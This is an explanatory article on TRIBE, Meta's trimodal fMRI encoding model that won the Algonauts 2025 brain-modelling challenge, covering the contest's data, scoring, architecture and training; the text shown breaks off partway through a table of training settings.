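# TRIBE, Meta's winning brain encoding model in the Algonauts 2025 challenge

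## What did the Algonauts 2025 challenge ask teams to predict?

TRIBE (Trimodal Brain Encoder) is a neural network that predicts people's brain activity as they watch films, using the films' images, sound and dialogue. Five researchers at Meta AI built it, and *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. In summer 2025, the model won the Algonauts 2025 challenge, a public brain-modelling contest with a nominal field of more than 260 teams.

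Four people each watched almost 80 hours of television and film inside a brain scanner. The organisers released most of the brain recordings together with the footage, but held back the recordings for the last 12 hours or so. Teams had to predict these missing recordings, giving one number for every 1.49 seconds of footage for each of 1,000 regions of the cortex in each person.

### What the scanner measures

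Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Haemoglobin behaves differently in a magnetic field depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the scanner detects a small change, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

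The BOLD signal is delayed as well as indirect. Gallant Lab's *Visualize the hemodynamic response*, a tutorial on modelling fMRI data, attributes the delay to neurovascular coupling, the process by which active neurons draw in more blood. The signal hardly changes at first, peaks roughly five seconds after the event and then takes ten seconds or more to settle. If a door slams one minute into a scene, the auditory cortex responds within a fraction of a second, but the BOLD response peaks at about 1:05, mixed with responses to whatever came just before and after. Any model of these recordings therefore has to use earlier moments in the film, and it cannot distinguish events that occur within a second or so of each other.

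The scanner records one image of the whole brain at a time, and the interval between images is called the repetition time (TR). The TR in the challenge data was 1.49 seconds, which gives about 2,400 images per hour of film. The organisers split the transcripts into intervals of the same length. According to the Algonauts Project's data guide, each row of a transcript contains the words that ended within one interval, and the row is empty if the interval has no speech.

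Each image consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue, which are too numerous and noisy for a contest to score one by one. The organisers therefore aligned every brain to a common template and used the Schaefer atlas, which divides the cortex into 1,000 functional regions called parcels. Each parcel's signal is the average over its voxels. Averaging reduces noise but removes any pattern finer than a parcel. The atlas covers only the cortex, so the "whole-brain" prediction described in papers on the contest excludes deeper structures such as the hippocampus and the amygdala.

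According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the processed data express each parcel's signal relative to its own mean and spread within a recording session of about 15 minutes. Teams therefore had to predict the pattern of rises and falls in each parcel's signal rather than its absolute level.

### Encoding models and the standard linear method

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus, while a decoding model tries to recover the stimulus, such as a picture the person saw, from recorded brain activity. The contest asked for encoding models. TRIBE, for example, needs brain recordings for training but makes its predictions from the film alone.

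In *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, the organisers, Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025), argue that predicting brain responses can help researchers understand the brain, though they concede that better prediction does not by itself explain anything about it. A correct theory should predict well, so testing predictions can rule out theories that don't. Comparing models shows which of their properties improve prediction, which suggests hypotheses about brain mechanisms. A good model can also easily simulate responses to any number of new stimuli, so researchers can search for effects on a computer before testing them in people.

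For some years the usual way to build an encoding model has been to take features from existing AI models. *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (Scholz, Bagga and colleagues, 2025), the report of the tenth-placed team, describes the procedure. The team ran the films through several models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Llama, a language model. As features, they used the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, rather than the outputs themselves. They then reduced these to at most 2,000 features per TR with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

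Next comes the delay. To predict the brain at time *t*, the team took features from about 5 seconds earlier and, in a typical setting, also from about 6.5 seconds earlier. The last step is a weighted sum. For one parcel, with *n* features and a single delay *d*, the prediction is

ŷ(*t*) = w₁x₁(*t* − *d*) + w₂x₂(*t* − *d*) + … + wₙxₙ(*t* − *d*)

where x₁ to xₙ are the features and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the computer fits to the training recordings. Every parcel has its own weights, and so, usually, does every person. Each further delay adds another *n* terms. With 2,000 features at three time points, which was the best setting for Whisper, one parcel needs 6,000 weights, and ordinary least squares would use some of them to fit noise. Ridge regression guards against this. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, α(w₁² + w₂² + …), so that a weight grows large only if it pays for itself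 in accuracy.

Researchers can handle the lag in different ways. Scholz and colleagues fixed a minimum delay in advance. The Gallant Lab's tutorials instead use several delayed copies of the features and fit a separate weight to each, which recovers the shape of the blood response in each voxel from the data. One tutorial, *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with WordNet features*, recommends four delays when the scanner takes an image every two seconds.

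The method is simple but works better than one might expect. Scholz and colleagues trained it on the first participant's recordings for five seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and tested it on the sixth. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.196 using only Whisper's features, 0.162 using only Llama's, and 0.156 using only a video network's.

The weakness of a linear model is that each feature's contribution to the weighted sum doesn't depend on the other features. If a parcel responds to a smile only when the smile contradicts the spoken line, a linear model can capture that only if some AI feature already encodes the combination. D'Ascoli and colleagues call linear equivalence between AI representations and those of the brain "a likely incorrect assumption", and they designed TRIBE not to rely on it.

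### The contest and its recordings

The Algonauts Project has run a challenge every two years since it launched in 2019. The 2025 organisers came from the Freie Universität Berlin, Goethe University Frankfurt, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Université de Montréal and the research centre of the Université de Montréal's geriatric institute. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), whose team came fourth that year, recount in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that the 2019, 2021 and 2023 editions used still images and short videos. The 2021 edition used three-second clips seen by ten people. Clips that short have no plot and barely any dialogue, so a network trained to recognise images could do well. The 2025 edition used full episodes and films with sound, where a viewer's response at any moment may depend on a line spoken minutes before. Gifford has announced that the 2027 edition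 will move to video games, where people act as well as watch.

The recordings came from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling (CNeuroMod) in Montreal. Most fMRI studies scan many people for about an hour each, but CNeuroMod recruited three women and three men aged 31 to 47 and scanned them over five years. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) reports a total of about 200 hours of fMRI per person, and films account for well under half of that. The participants also played video games, listened to stories and did memory tasks. They wore headcases to keep their heads still, since even small movements corrupt an fMRI signal.

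Four of the six agreed to the release of their data without restrictions, and these four were the subjects of the challenge. The numbering skips one of the others, which is why results tables list subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5. So few people cannot stand for humanity, and nothing in the contest tested whether a model would work on a fifth person. What the design offers is enough data to model each individual closely. This is how Gifford and colleagues divided the material:

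| Material | Hours per person | Brain recordings | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, seasons 1 to 6 | 55 | Released | Training |
| *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life* | 10 | Released | Training |
| *Friends*, season 7 | 10 | Withheld | Test in the first phase |
| Films undisclosed until the final week | 2 | Withheld | Test that decided the winner |

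With one brain image every 1.49 seconds, the 65 hours of training material produced roughly 157,000 images per person. That is a very large dataset for neuroscience, but tiny compared with the text used to train language models. The participants watched most *Friends* episodes in two segments of about 12 minutes, largely in the order of the series. The data are nearly complete, with one of these segments missing for subject 2 and three for subject 5. The participants saw *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice. Researchers later used the repeats to estimate how much of the signal is noise, because differences between the same person's responses to the same scene cannot come from the film alone.

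### Two phases and one deciding test

The first phase ran from 6 January to 6 July 2025. Teams trained their models and uploaded predictions for season 7 of *Friends* to Codabench, a website that hosts such contests. A program there compared the predictions with the withheld recordings and updated a public leaderboard. Teams could submit as often as they liked, which is useful for developing a model but makes the scores a poor basis for judging, because a team that submits a hundred variants and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.

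Season 7 was also an easy test because it resembles the training material, with the same six friends, apartments and laughter track as the 55 hours before it. Such a test is called in-distribution, and a model can do well on it by picking up regularities peculiar to one sitcom. Withholding a complete season did at least avoid the cruder error of dividing single fMRI images at random between training and test sets. Neighbouring images resemble each other, so the model would in effect have trained on much of the test set. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for encoding models, lists splits that minimise such leakage among the critical choices for continuous recordings.

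For the second phase, from 6 to 13 July, the organisers released two hours of footage that no team had known about. CNeuroMod had recorded the responses specially, in what Boyle and colleagues call a "secret dataset". Corsico, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *The ISLab Solution to the Algonauts Challenge 2025*, list six films: *Pulp Fiction*, the Japanese animation *Princess Mononoke*, the cartoon *World of Tomorrow*, the nature series *Planet Earth*, the French-language *Passe-partout* and a silent Charlie Chaplin film in black and white. This material was out-of-distribution, meaning of a different kind from anything in the training set, or at least from most of it. (The training set did contain three Hollywood features and a nature documentary, so *Pulp Fiction* and *Planet Earth* lie closer to it than Chaplin does.)

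Each team had one week to make at most ten submissions from a single account, and using a second account meant disqualification. Corsico and colleagues, who placed eighth, had to improvise during that week. They had no dialogue to give their model for the Chaplin film, so they fed it a constant "no speech" signal. They also switched to a different video network for Chaplin and *Planet Earth*, because the one they had used for *Friends* had been trained mainly on clips of common human actions.

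Only the score on these six films counted towards the prizes. Gifford and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a model of the brain should work for a broad range of stimuli, and that two models with similar scores on familiar material may differ on new material. Harel (2025) supports this concern in *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization*, which compared encoding models of people playing video games. All the models predicted brain activity about equally well on the game levels used for training, but none generalized to new levels, and the drop in accuracy was generally larger than the differences between the models. In the Algonauts challenge, the rule changed the order at the top. On the *Friends* leaderboard that Corsico and colleagues reproduce, the team NCG ranked first with 0.320 and TRIBE second with 0.319.

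Otherwise, teams could use any model from any source, trained on any data except brain recordings for the test material. The six films were new to the part of each entry that had learned from brain recordings, but not necessarily to the pretrained AI models that supplied the features. If a language model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may well have included the script of *Pulp Fiction*. It would not have included the brain responses, which stayed private, but the films were "out-of-distribution" in a weaker sense than the term suggests.

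To be considered, teams had to post a report of about four to eight pages on a public preprint server, and the top three also had to release their code. The Algonauts Project (2025) offered the top three teams 9,000, 5,000 and 3,000 euros and a talk at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in Amsterdam in August 2025. Outsiders can therefore compare the leading entries in detail, except for the fifth-place entry from the University of Arkansas, whose team released no report, as Scotti and Tripathy note.

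### How the scoring worked

The score rests on the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two series rise and fall together. For a predicted series *x* and a recorded series *y*, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation, r, runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose a parcel's recorded signal over four images is 1, 2, 3, 4, and a model predicts 2, 1, 4, 3. Both series have a mean of 2.5. The products of the deviations add up to 3, each sum of squares is 5, and r is 3/5, or 0.6. The model captures the general rise but not the details. A prediction of 10, 20, 30, 40 would have scored 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Teams therefore had to predict the timing and shape of each parcel's activity but not its size.

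In the deciding phase, the scoring program computed one such correlation for each combination of parcel, film and person. It then averaged over parcels, films and people, in that order. The effect can be seen in a hypothetical contest with two parcels, two people and two films, one lasting 10 minutes and the other 40.

| Viewer | Short film: parcels A and B | Long film: parcels A and B | Average over films |
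|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 and 0.30, average 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.50, average 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.00 and 0.20, average 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.40, average 0.30 | 0.20 |

The final score is 0.25, the average of 0.30 and 0.20. If the films had been weighted by length, the long one would have counted four times as much as the short one, and the score would have been 0.31. The actual rule weights them equally, so each minute of the short film counts more. In the real contest, each of the six films decided a sixth of the result, so a model that failed on silent film was not penalized any less because silent film took up little of the two hours.

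For season 7 of *Friends*, the program instead computed a single correlation for each parcel and person across all episodes, then averaged over parcels and people.

Parcels also count equally, regardless of how much they have to do with watching a film, so the average hides large differences. When Corsico and colleagues tested one of their models on season 6 of *Friends*, it scored 0.39 in the visual areas and only 0.11 in the limbic network, a set of regions associated with emotion and memory. Every entry's overall score was lowered by the many parcels that are harder to predict.

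The number is also a raw correlation. Every BOLD signal includes noise from the scanner, the heartbeat and stray thoughts, which no model could predict from a film. The Algonauts Project (2021) corrected for this by ranking teams on noise-normalised correlation, which expresses a score relative to the best score possible given the noise. The 2025 edition did not, so its scores look low and cannot be compared with those from 2021.

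### The field and the baseline

The number of teams TRIBE beat depends on which teams are counted. D'Ascoli and colleagues write 263 in one place and 262 in another, while Paper Notes' *TRIBE*, a summary of the version accepted for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, gives 267. But when submissions closed, the Algonauts Project thanked the "60+ Teams who participated", and Scholz and colleagues counted 27 submissions in the second stage. Most likely, about 260 teams registered, about a quarter of them submitted predictions at some point, and 27 completed the final week. If so, TRIBE's competition on the unfamiliar films was about a tenth of the size that the figures above 260 suggest.

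The organisers also supplied a baseline, a standard linear model with one source of features for each type of input. For video it used SlowFast R50, a network that picks up appearance and motion, and for sound it used a conventional summary of the frequency spectrum, according to Hugging Face's *Saved Features for Algonauts '25 Dataset*. It used BERT, an older language model, for the words. Gifford and colleagues report that this baseline had a mean correlation of 0.20 on season 7 of *Friends* and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films.

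In a single parcel, a correlation of 0.20 means that the prediction accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the recorded signal (the square of 0.20), and a correlation of 0.09 means that it accounts for less than 1 percent. The baseline was fairly easy to beat on *Friends*, the familiar material, where it ranked 34th. The new films were harder to predict, and the baseline's accuracy fell by more than half on them. TRIBE's winning score on those films was 0.21, slightly above the baseline's score on *Friends*.

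## How does TRIBE turn a film into predicted brain activity?

TRIBE begins much as the organisers' baseline does, by running a film through existing AI models and collecting their internal activations. It then feeds these activations into a neural network with nearly a billion weights, whereas the baseline uses a weighted sum for each parcel. The network takes in picture, sound and dialogue together, about two and a half minutes at a time, and predicts activity in all 1,000 parcels for any of the four people.

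### Three limits of earlier models

Earlier encoding models were linear, and each covered only one person and used one kind of input. D'Ascoli and colleagues designed the network to remove these three limits.

A linear model can't represent a parcel that responds only when a smile accompanies a hostile line. Let *a* be 1 when a character smiles and *b* be 1 when the line is hostile, with each 0 otherwise. A weighted sum, w₁*a* + w₂*b*, must give 0 for a smile alone, so w₁ must be 0. It must also give 0 for a hostile line alone, so w₂ must be 0 too, and the sum is then 0 even when the smile and the line occur together. Neural networks can represent this response because they consist largely of simple non-linear steps like max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

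Researchers usually fit a separate model to each person because people's brains respond differently to the same film. But each model then learns from only one person's recordings, which in the challenge were 65 of the 260 hours available. Much of what a model has to learn, such as which sounds are speech, is presumably the same for all four people.

Most earlier models also used features from a single modality, so they could not capture how the brain combines sight and hearing. D'Ascoli and colleagues cite evidence that the senses interact even in the primary sensory areas, where sights and sounds first reach the cortex.

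Other researchers had already removed some of these limits. Some trained non-linear networks to predict brain responses, but from visual or linguistic features alone. Others took features from AI models that process images and text together, but mapped them to the brain linearly. D'Ascoli and colleagues object that most such models handle only still images and text, and tend to perform worse than models that specialise in one modality. Their more fundamental objection is that these models may combine modalities quite differently from the brain. TRIBE therefore uses a specialist model for each modality and learns from the brain recordings how to combine their features.

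### What happens to a scene

Suppose that 1 minute and 10 seconds into an episode, a door slams and someone says "Hi, Rachel". Three pretrained models, called feature extractors, process this moment. Each turns its input into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for similar inputs. The extractors' weights stay fixed while TRIBE trains, so the team could run each film through them once and store the embeddings.

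Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta with about three billion weights, processes the dialogue. For each word, its input is that word and up to 1,024 words before it in the transcript. Llama splits some words into several pieces, and TRIBE averages the embeddings of the pieces. The earlier words affect the embedding, so "Rachel" has a different embedding in a greeting than in an argument about her. Since 1,024 words amount to several minutes of conversation, the embedding can also reflect events from much earlier in the episode.

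TRIBE feeds the soundtrack to Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, in 60-second chunks. The model produces 50 embeddings per second, which TRIBE reduces to two per second. The embeddings can reflect things missing from the transcript, such as a slamming door, a laugh track or the tone of a greeting.

TRIBE uses the "giant" version of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, to process the picture. Every half second, V-JEPA 2 processes 64 frames that cover the preceding four seconds, so each set overlaps the previous one by 3.5 seconds. The frames for the greeting run from 1:06 to 1:10.

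V-JEPA 2 divides the frames into small blocks and computes an embedding for each one. Hugging Face's *V-JEPA 2-AC ViT-g (action-conditioned world model)*, which documents a related version, gives a frame size of 256 by 256 pixels and blocks of 16 by 16 pixels spanning two frames. At those sizes, 64 frames contain 8,192 blocks. TRIBE averages the embeddings of all the blocks into one, because the full set would have been too large to handle.

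The average can still indicate that the shot contains a door and a person, but it loses most of the information about where they are. D'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to worsen predictions in the early visual areas, which form a map of the visual field. A door on the left of that field activates a different patch of cortex from a door on the right. The contest's parcels already blur this map, so averaging probably reduced TRIBE's accuracy less than it would have for a model with finer targets.

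Of the three feature sets, only the audio contains information about what comes next. The text embeddings depend on earlier words and the video embeddings on earlier frames, but Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 processes each 60-second chunk of audio as a whole. If the chunks start at the beginning of the episode, the audio embedding for 1:10 reflects the previous 10 seconds of sound and the following 50, which the person in the scanner had not yet heard.

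### Putting the features on one timeline

Words occur at irregular intervals, while the audio model produces 50 embeddings per second. TRIBE puts everything on a common grid of two steps per second. For the text, it adds up the embeddings of all the words that overlap each half-second step, and a step with no speech gets zeros. According to Paper Notes' summary of the conference version, d'Ascoli and colleagues tried various step rates and found that two per second worked best.

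TRIBE next has to shrink the features. Each extractor is a stack of layers (28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 40 in V-JEPA 2), and each layer produces its own embedding of the input. Lower layers tend to stay close to the raw input, while higher ones represent more abstract properties. Keeping all 28 text layers, at 3,072 numbers each, would produce 86,016 numbers per step for the text alone.

In its standard setting, TRIBE discards the lower half of each stack and divides the upper half into two groups, covering 50 to 75 percent and 75 to 100 percent of the depth. It averages the layers within each group and joins the two averages end to end. Some of the 1,000 models in the final entry used other groupings. According to the preprint, the grouping is meant to retain both low-level and high-level information, which fits poorly with discarding the lower half. A better reason, given in Paper Notes' summary,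 is that d'Ascoli and colleagues found that deeper layers gave better predictions in the associative cortex, which combines information from several sources.

TRIBE then passes each modality through a linear layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. This reduces each modality to 1,024 numbers, which a normalisation step puts on a similar scale. The weights in these layers are the first in the pipeline to be learned from brain recordings. Finally, TRIBE joins the three sets of numbers into one list of 3,072 for each half second.

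| Modality | Extractor | What the features for one moment draw on | Numbers per layer | After joining two groups | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama-3.2-3B | The word and the 1,024 words before it | 3,072 | 6,144 | 1,024 |
| Audio | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | The 60-second chunk that contains it | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Video | V-JEPA 2 | The preceding four seconds | 1,408 | 2,816 | 1,024 |

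If a modality is missing, such as dialogue in the Chaplin film, TRIBE uses zeros in its place. It can still work with the remaining inputs because modalities were randomly blanked during training, a technique called modality dropout.

Published descriptions of TRIBE differ on two of the sizes in the table. The main text of the preprint by d'Ascoli and colleagues gives 2,048 numbers for text and 1,280 for video, but the preprint's diagram and Paper Notes' summary give 3,072 and 1,408. The larger figures are almost certainly right. Configuration files on Hugging Face list a width of 3,072 for a model derived from Llama-3.2-3B and 2,048 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The instructions in *algonauts-2025*, Facebook Research's public code for TRIBE, specify the 3B model.

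The video figures follow the same pattern. Hugging Face's *V-JEPA2 ViT-g → MLX (TRIBE vision backbone)*, a converted copy of the video model, lists a width of 1,408. A width of 1,280 belongs to a class of smaller models, such as the I-JEPA image model on Hugging Face. The smaller numbers may come from an early version of TRIBE that used smaller extractors.

D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) repeat the smaller widths in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, their paper on the successor model, TRIBE v2. But AlphaNeural's *TRIBE v2*, a description of the released model, lists the larger widths, and the size of the released file on Hugging Face, 708.9 million bytes, supports them. At four bytes per weight, and assuming a single output layer for the average viewer, the published settings would produce a file of 708.7 million bytes with the larger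 widths and 705.2 million with the smaller ones.

### How the transformer combines moments

Each list of 3,072 numbers describes half a second of film, but the brain's response at any moment also depends on what came before. TRIBE uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to combine these half-second steps. The transformer takes in 100 TRs at a time, which is 149 seconds of film, or 298 steps and about 915,000 numbers.

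Before the first layer, TRIBE adds two learned lists of 3,072 numbers to every step. One list, the position embedding, marks the step's place in the window. Without it, attention, the main operation in a transformer, would ignore order and treat a slam before the greeting the same as a slam after it. The other list, the subject embedding, is the same at every step but differs between people, which lets the network process the same scene slightly differently for each person.

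The transformer has eight layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, every step collects information from the other steps. The layer computes three lists for each step, called the query, the key and the value, all of them weighted sums of the step's numbers. The share of its attention that step *i* gives to step *j* is

a(*i*, *j*) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √*d*)

where qᵢ is the query of step *i*, kⱼ is the key of step *j*, *d* is the length of these lists, and the sum runs over all 298 steps. The shares add up to 1. Step *i* then receives an average of all the values, weighted by the shares. If the query for the greeting closely matches the key for the slam, a large part of what it receives will come from the slam.

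Each layer carries out this operation eight times in parallel, with different weights each time, so these eight "heads" can pick out different relationships. For example, one head might draw mostly on recent sounds, and another on the last time the same person spoke.

The second part of each layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each step separately. It expands the step's 3,072 numbers into a longer list, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 3,072. Since each step now contains information from all three modalities, the network can respond to combinations such as a smile and a hostile line of dialogue.

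The share of attention each moment gets in TRIBE depends on what is happening in the film, so it can change from scene to scene. A moment from two minutes ago can count for more than a moment from two seconds ago if it is more relevant. A linear model with several delays, by contrast, gives a sound from five seconds ago the same weight throughout the film.

Attention also runs in both directions. In the settings for TRIBE v2 on Hugging Face, the option that would restrict each step to earlier ones is off, and transformer encoders like the one in TRIBE normally have no such restriction. So although only the audio features are themselves computed from later material, a prediction can also draw on later pictures and words, up to the end of the window. This suits a contest to predict recordings from complete films, but it means TRIBE doesn't simulate a viewer, who at 1:10 doesn't know what will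 happen at 1:40. A researcher could not use the model as it stands to argue that some brain region anticipates events.

The transformer's output still has 298 steps, while the scanner recorded 100 images in the same time. TRIBE averages neighbouring steps to produce 100 outputs. The rule appears in Docs.rs' *tribev2 0.0.4*, a third-party version of the TRIBE v2 code. Counting from zero, output *n* averages the steps from 2.98*n*, rounded down, up to but not including 2.98(*n* + 1), rounded up. For example, output 47 averages steps 140 to 143, which cover the film from 1:10 to 1:12. Ninety-six outputs average four steps and the other four average three. Most neighbouring outputs share one step.

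### How TRIBE handles the blood-flow delay

If a door slams at 1:10 in the film, the brain response measured by the scanner peaks at about 1:15. TRIBE handles most of this lag by shifting the recordings five seconds earlier relative to the film, according to Paper Notes' summary of the conference version. The output for 1:10 therefore has to match the brain image from 1:15, and a window of film from 0:00 to 2:29 is paired with brain images from 0:05 to 2:34.

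The preprint does not mention the shift, but evidence from TRIBE v2, the model's successor, supports it. The v2 settings on Hugging Face include an offset of 5.0 seconds. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which uses v2 to generate artificial brain data, also describes predictions that begin five seconds after the stimulus.

A fixed shift is only approximate, because the response is spread over ten seconds or more and its timing varies somewhat across the brain. Many researchers handle the spread by replacing each feature with a weighted average of its recent values, using weights from a standard response curve. TRIBE doesn't use such a curve. Its position embeddings encode how far apart two time steps are, and the transformer learns from the recordings which distances matter.

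D'Ascoli and colleagues also built a linear model to compare with TRIBE v2, using the same five-second offset and a window of nine brain images. Much like the Gallant Lab's models, it has a fixed set of weights for each delay, so the weights can't adapt to the scene.

The transformer appears to have learned a sensible delay. Paper Notes reports that d'Ascoli and colleagues found that attention shares peaked at 5 to 10 seconds from the current moment, in line with the known response to brain activity. This makes sense if the interval is counted back from the brain image. If it were counted back from the shifted position, the total delay would be 10 to 15 seconds, too long for a response that peaks after about five. The finding is only suggestive, because information can pass between steps through several layers, and attention shares don't reveal everything a network uses.

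Because TRIBE divides the film into windows, it has little earlier film to use when making the first predictions in each window, although the text features for those moments can still reflect several minutes of dialogue.

### One output layer for each person

Up to this point, TRIBE uses the same weights for all four people, except for the subject embedding. The last stage, the subject layer, has a separate block of weights for each person. Like the standard linear method, it predicts each parcel's activity as a weighted sum of its inputs, which here are the transformer's 3,072 outputs for each image. These outputs are combinations of features that TRIBE learned in order to predict brain activity, whereas the standard method uses the features directly from AI models trained for other purposes.

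TRIBE averages the steps and then applies the subject layer, while the code for its successor on Docs.rs does the reverse. The order doesn't change the result, because an average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

For each window, the subject layer produces 100 images of 1,000 parcels, or 100,000 numbers, for one person. To predict another person's responses to the same scene, TRIBE uses that person's subject embedding and block of weights.

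The design lets the recordings of all four people train the same transformer. It relies on the assumption that people differ mainly in how a common set of responses maps onto their cortex, though the subject embedding allows for some differences in how they process the film. TRIBE has no subject layer for a fifth person, so it cannot predict that person's responses without further training. TRIBE v2 later addressed this limitation.

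### The size of the model

Nearly all of TRIBE's weights are in the transformer, and most of them follow from its width of 3,072. In each layer, the attention part needs four square grids of weights: one each for the queries, keys and values, and one to mix the results of the eight heads. That makes 4 × 3,072² weights. The feed-forward network expands the list to four times its width, if TRIBE used the same factor as the TRIBE v2 settings on Hugging Face, and then compresses it again. Each direction takes 4 × 3,072² weights, so a layer has 12 × 3,072² in total, or about 113 million. For all eight layers, that comes to

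8 × 12 × 3,072² = 905,969,664

Projecting the three modalities adds about 11 million weights, and the subject layer adds 4 × 3,072 × 1,000, or about 12 million. Paper Notes gives a total of 980 million trainable weights for the model in the conference version of d'Ascoli and colleagues' paper. Implementation details presumably account for the remaining 5 percent. The total excludes the extractors, one of which, Llama-3.2-3B, has about three times as many weights as TRIBE trains.

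A linear model is much smaller. The best Whisper setting of Scholz and colleagues uses 6,000 weights per parcel, which comes to 6 million per person, or 24 million for all four people. TRIBE has about 40 times as many. It also has more weights than there are measurements to fit. The 157,000 images for each of four people, with 1,000 parcels per image, give about 628 million values, and neighbouring values are far from independent. A network this large could memorise much of its training data, so how well it predicts responses to new films depends heavily on how the team trained it.

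## How was TRIBE trained, and how were 1,000 models combined into one entry?

D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE without two common safeguards against memorising the training data: weight decay, which shrinks large weights much as ridge regression does, and ordinary dropout, which blanks random numbers inside a network. They relied instead on stopping the training early, averaging weights from its last stages and blanking whole modalities at random. For the contest entry, they also averaged the predictions of 1,000 models.

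### Training one model

Training starts from random weights. The network predicts brain activity for 16 windows of film, a loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and the AdamW optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The standard loss is the mean squared error, the average of (ŷ − y)² over all images and parcels, where ŷ is the prediction and y the recorded value.

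The contest scored correlation rather than the squared error used in training, but the two are closely related. Each parcel's recorded signal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within a session. If a prediction has correlation r with that signal, rescaling it can reduce the mean squared error to 1 − r² at best, or 0.91 for r = 0.3. The prediction reaches that minimum when its standard deviation is only 0.3, so a model trained on squared error tends to predict smaller rises and falls than those in the recordings. In *MIRAGE*, Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf attribute the smooth predictions of their 2026 model, which learned from the same recordings, to this loss.

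Squared error favours the parcels that are easiest to predict. Raising a parcel's correlation from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers 1 − r² by 0.0081, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers it by only 0.0021. Both improvements add the same amount to the contest score.

D'Ascoli and colleagues kept 10 percent of the recording sessions, or about 6.5 hours per person, out of training as a validation set. They withheld the same videos for all four people, because otherwise the shared transformer could have learned subject 1's responses to an episode and then scored well on subject 2's without having learned anything general. That advantage could have been large, because people's responses to a film are so similar. The fourth-placed team described a test of this similarity in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025). They predicted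 each person's responses to *Life* from the brain activity of the other three, and this worked better across the brain than their model based on the film itself.

Training lasts at most 15 epochs, or passes through the remaining recordings, and each epoch takes about 350 weight updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, rises to 0.0001 over the first tenth of training and then gradually falls. It starts low because large updates to random weights can make training fail, and it falls later so that the network can settle.

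After a certain point, further training mostly fits the model to noise in the recordings. D'Ascoli and colleagues therefore monitored the correlation on the validation set and stopped training when it no longer improved. They don't specify in the preprint how long they waited, but for TRIBE v2 they allowed three epochs without improvement.

They also used stochastic weight averaging, which saves the weights at the end of each epoch once the validation score is close to its plateau, then averages them into a single network. The settings list eight epochs for this. Averaging works here because the weights change little between late epochs, so each weight keeps much the same role. It would usually fail for two networks trained from different random starting points, because weights in the same position could have unrelated roles. Combining separate networks requires averaging their predictions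 instead.

### Blanking a modality during training

During training, TRIBE sets each modality's features to zero with probability 0.2, but always keeps at least one modality. If it redraws whenever all three would be zeroed, as TRIBE v2 does, all three are present about 52 percent of the time, one is missing about 39 percent of the time, and two are missing the rest of the time.

This modality dropout keeps the network from depending too heavily on one kind of input and prepares it for material that lacks one. A network that has learned to predict activity in a language area from dialogue and sound together may predict badly if the dialogue features are zero for an entire film, because it has hardly seen that combination. With modality dropout, about 13 percent of draws contain picture and sound but no text, as in the Chaplin film. D'Ascoli and colleagues later used the same blanking to study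 which modalities matter in which brain areas.

Scotti and Tripathy think modality dropout was probably especially useful for the Chaplin film. That is plausible, but the preprint does not compare models with and without it on that film. Even without modality dropout, the network would have received zeros in place of text during training whenever nobody was speaking, though rarely for two and a half minutes at a time.

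A simpler remedy also worked at least as well. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues replaced their predictions for the Chaplin film with those of a model that had no text features, and averaged 0.180 on it, compared with TRIBE's 0.169. Their earlier attempt, which gave the language model a dummy transcript of time stamps, had averaged 0.175. (They also left *Life* out of the training data for the second attempt, so the absence of text may not explain the whole difference between the two.)

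### How the 1,000 models differed

Each of the 1,000 models had its own random seeds, which set its initial weights and the order of its training data. D'Ascoli and colleagues also drew each model's settings at random from a grid:

| Setting | Standard value | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation, smooth L1, Huber |
| Probability of blanking a modality | 0.2 | 0 or 0.4 |
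| Division of each extractor's layers | 50–75% and 75–100% of the depth | Two halves; the upper half as one group; five equal groups |
| Reduction of the layers | Average within each group | Take single layers |
| Combination of the layer groups | Join end to end | Average |
| Combination of the modalities | Join end to end | Average |
| Subject embedding | Included | Left out |

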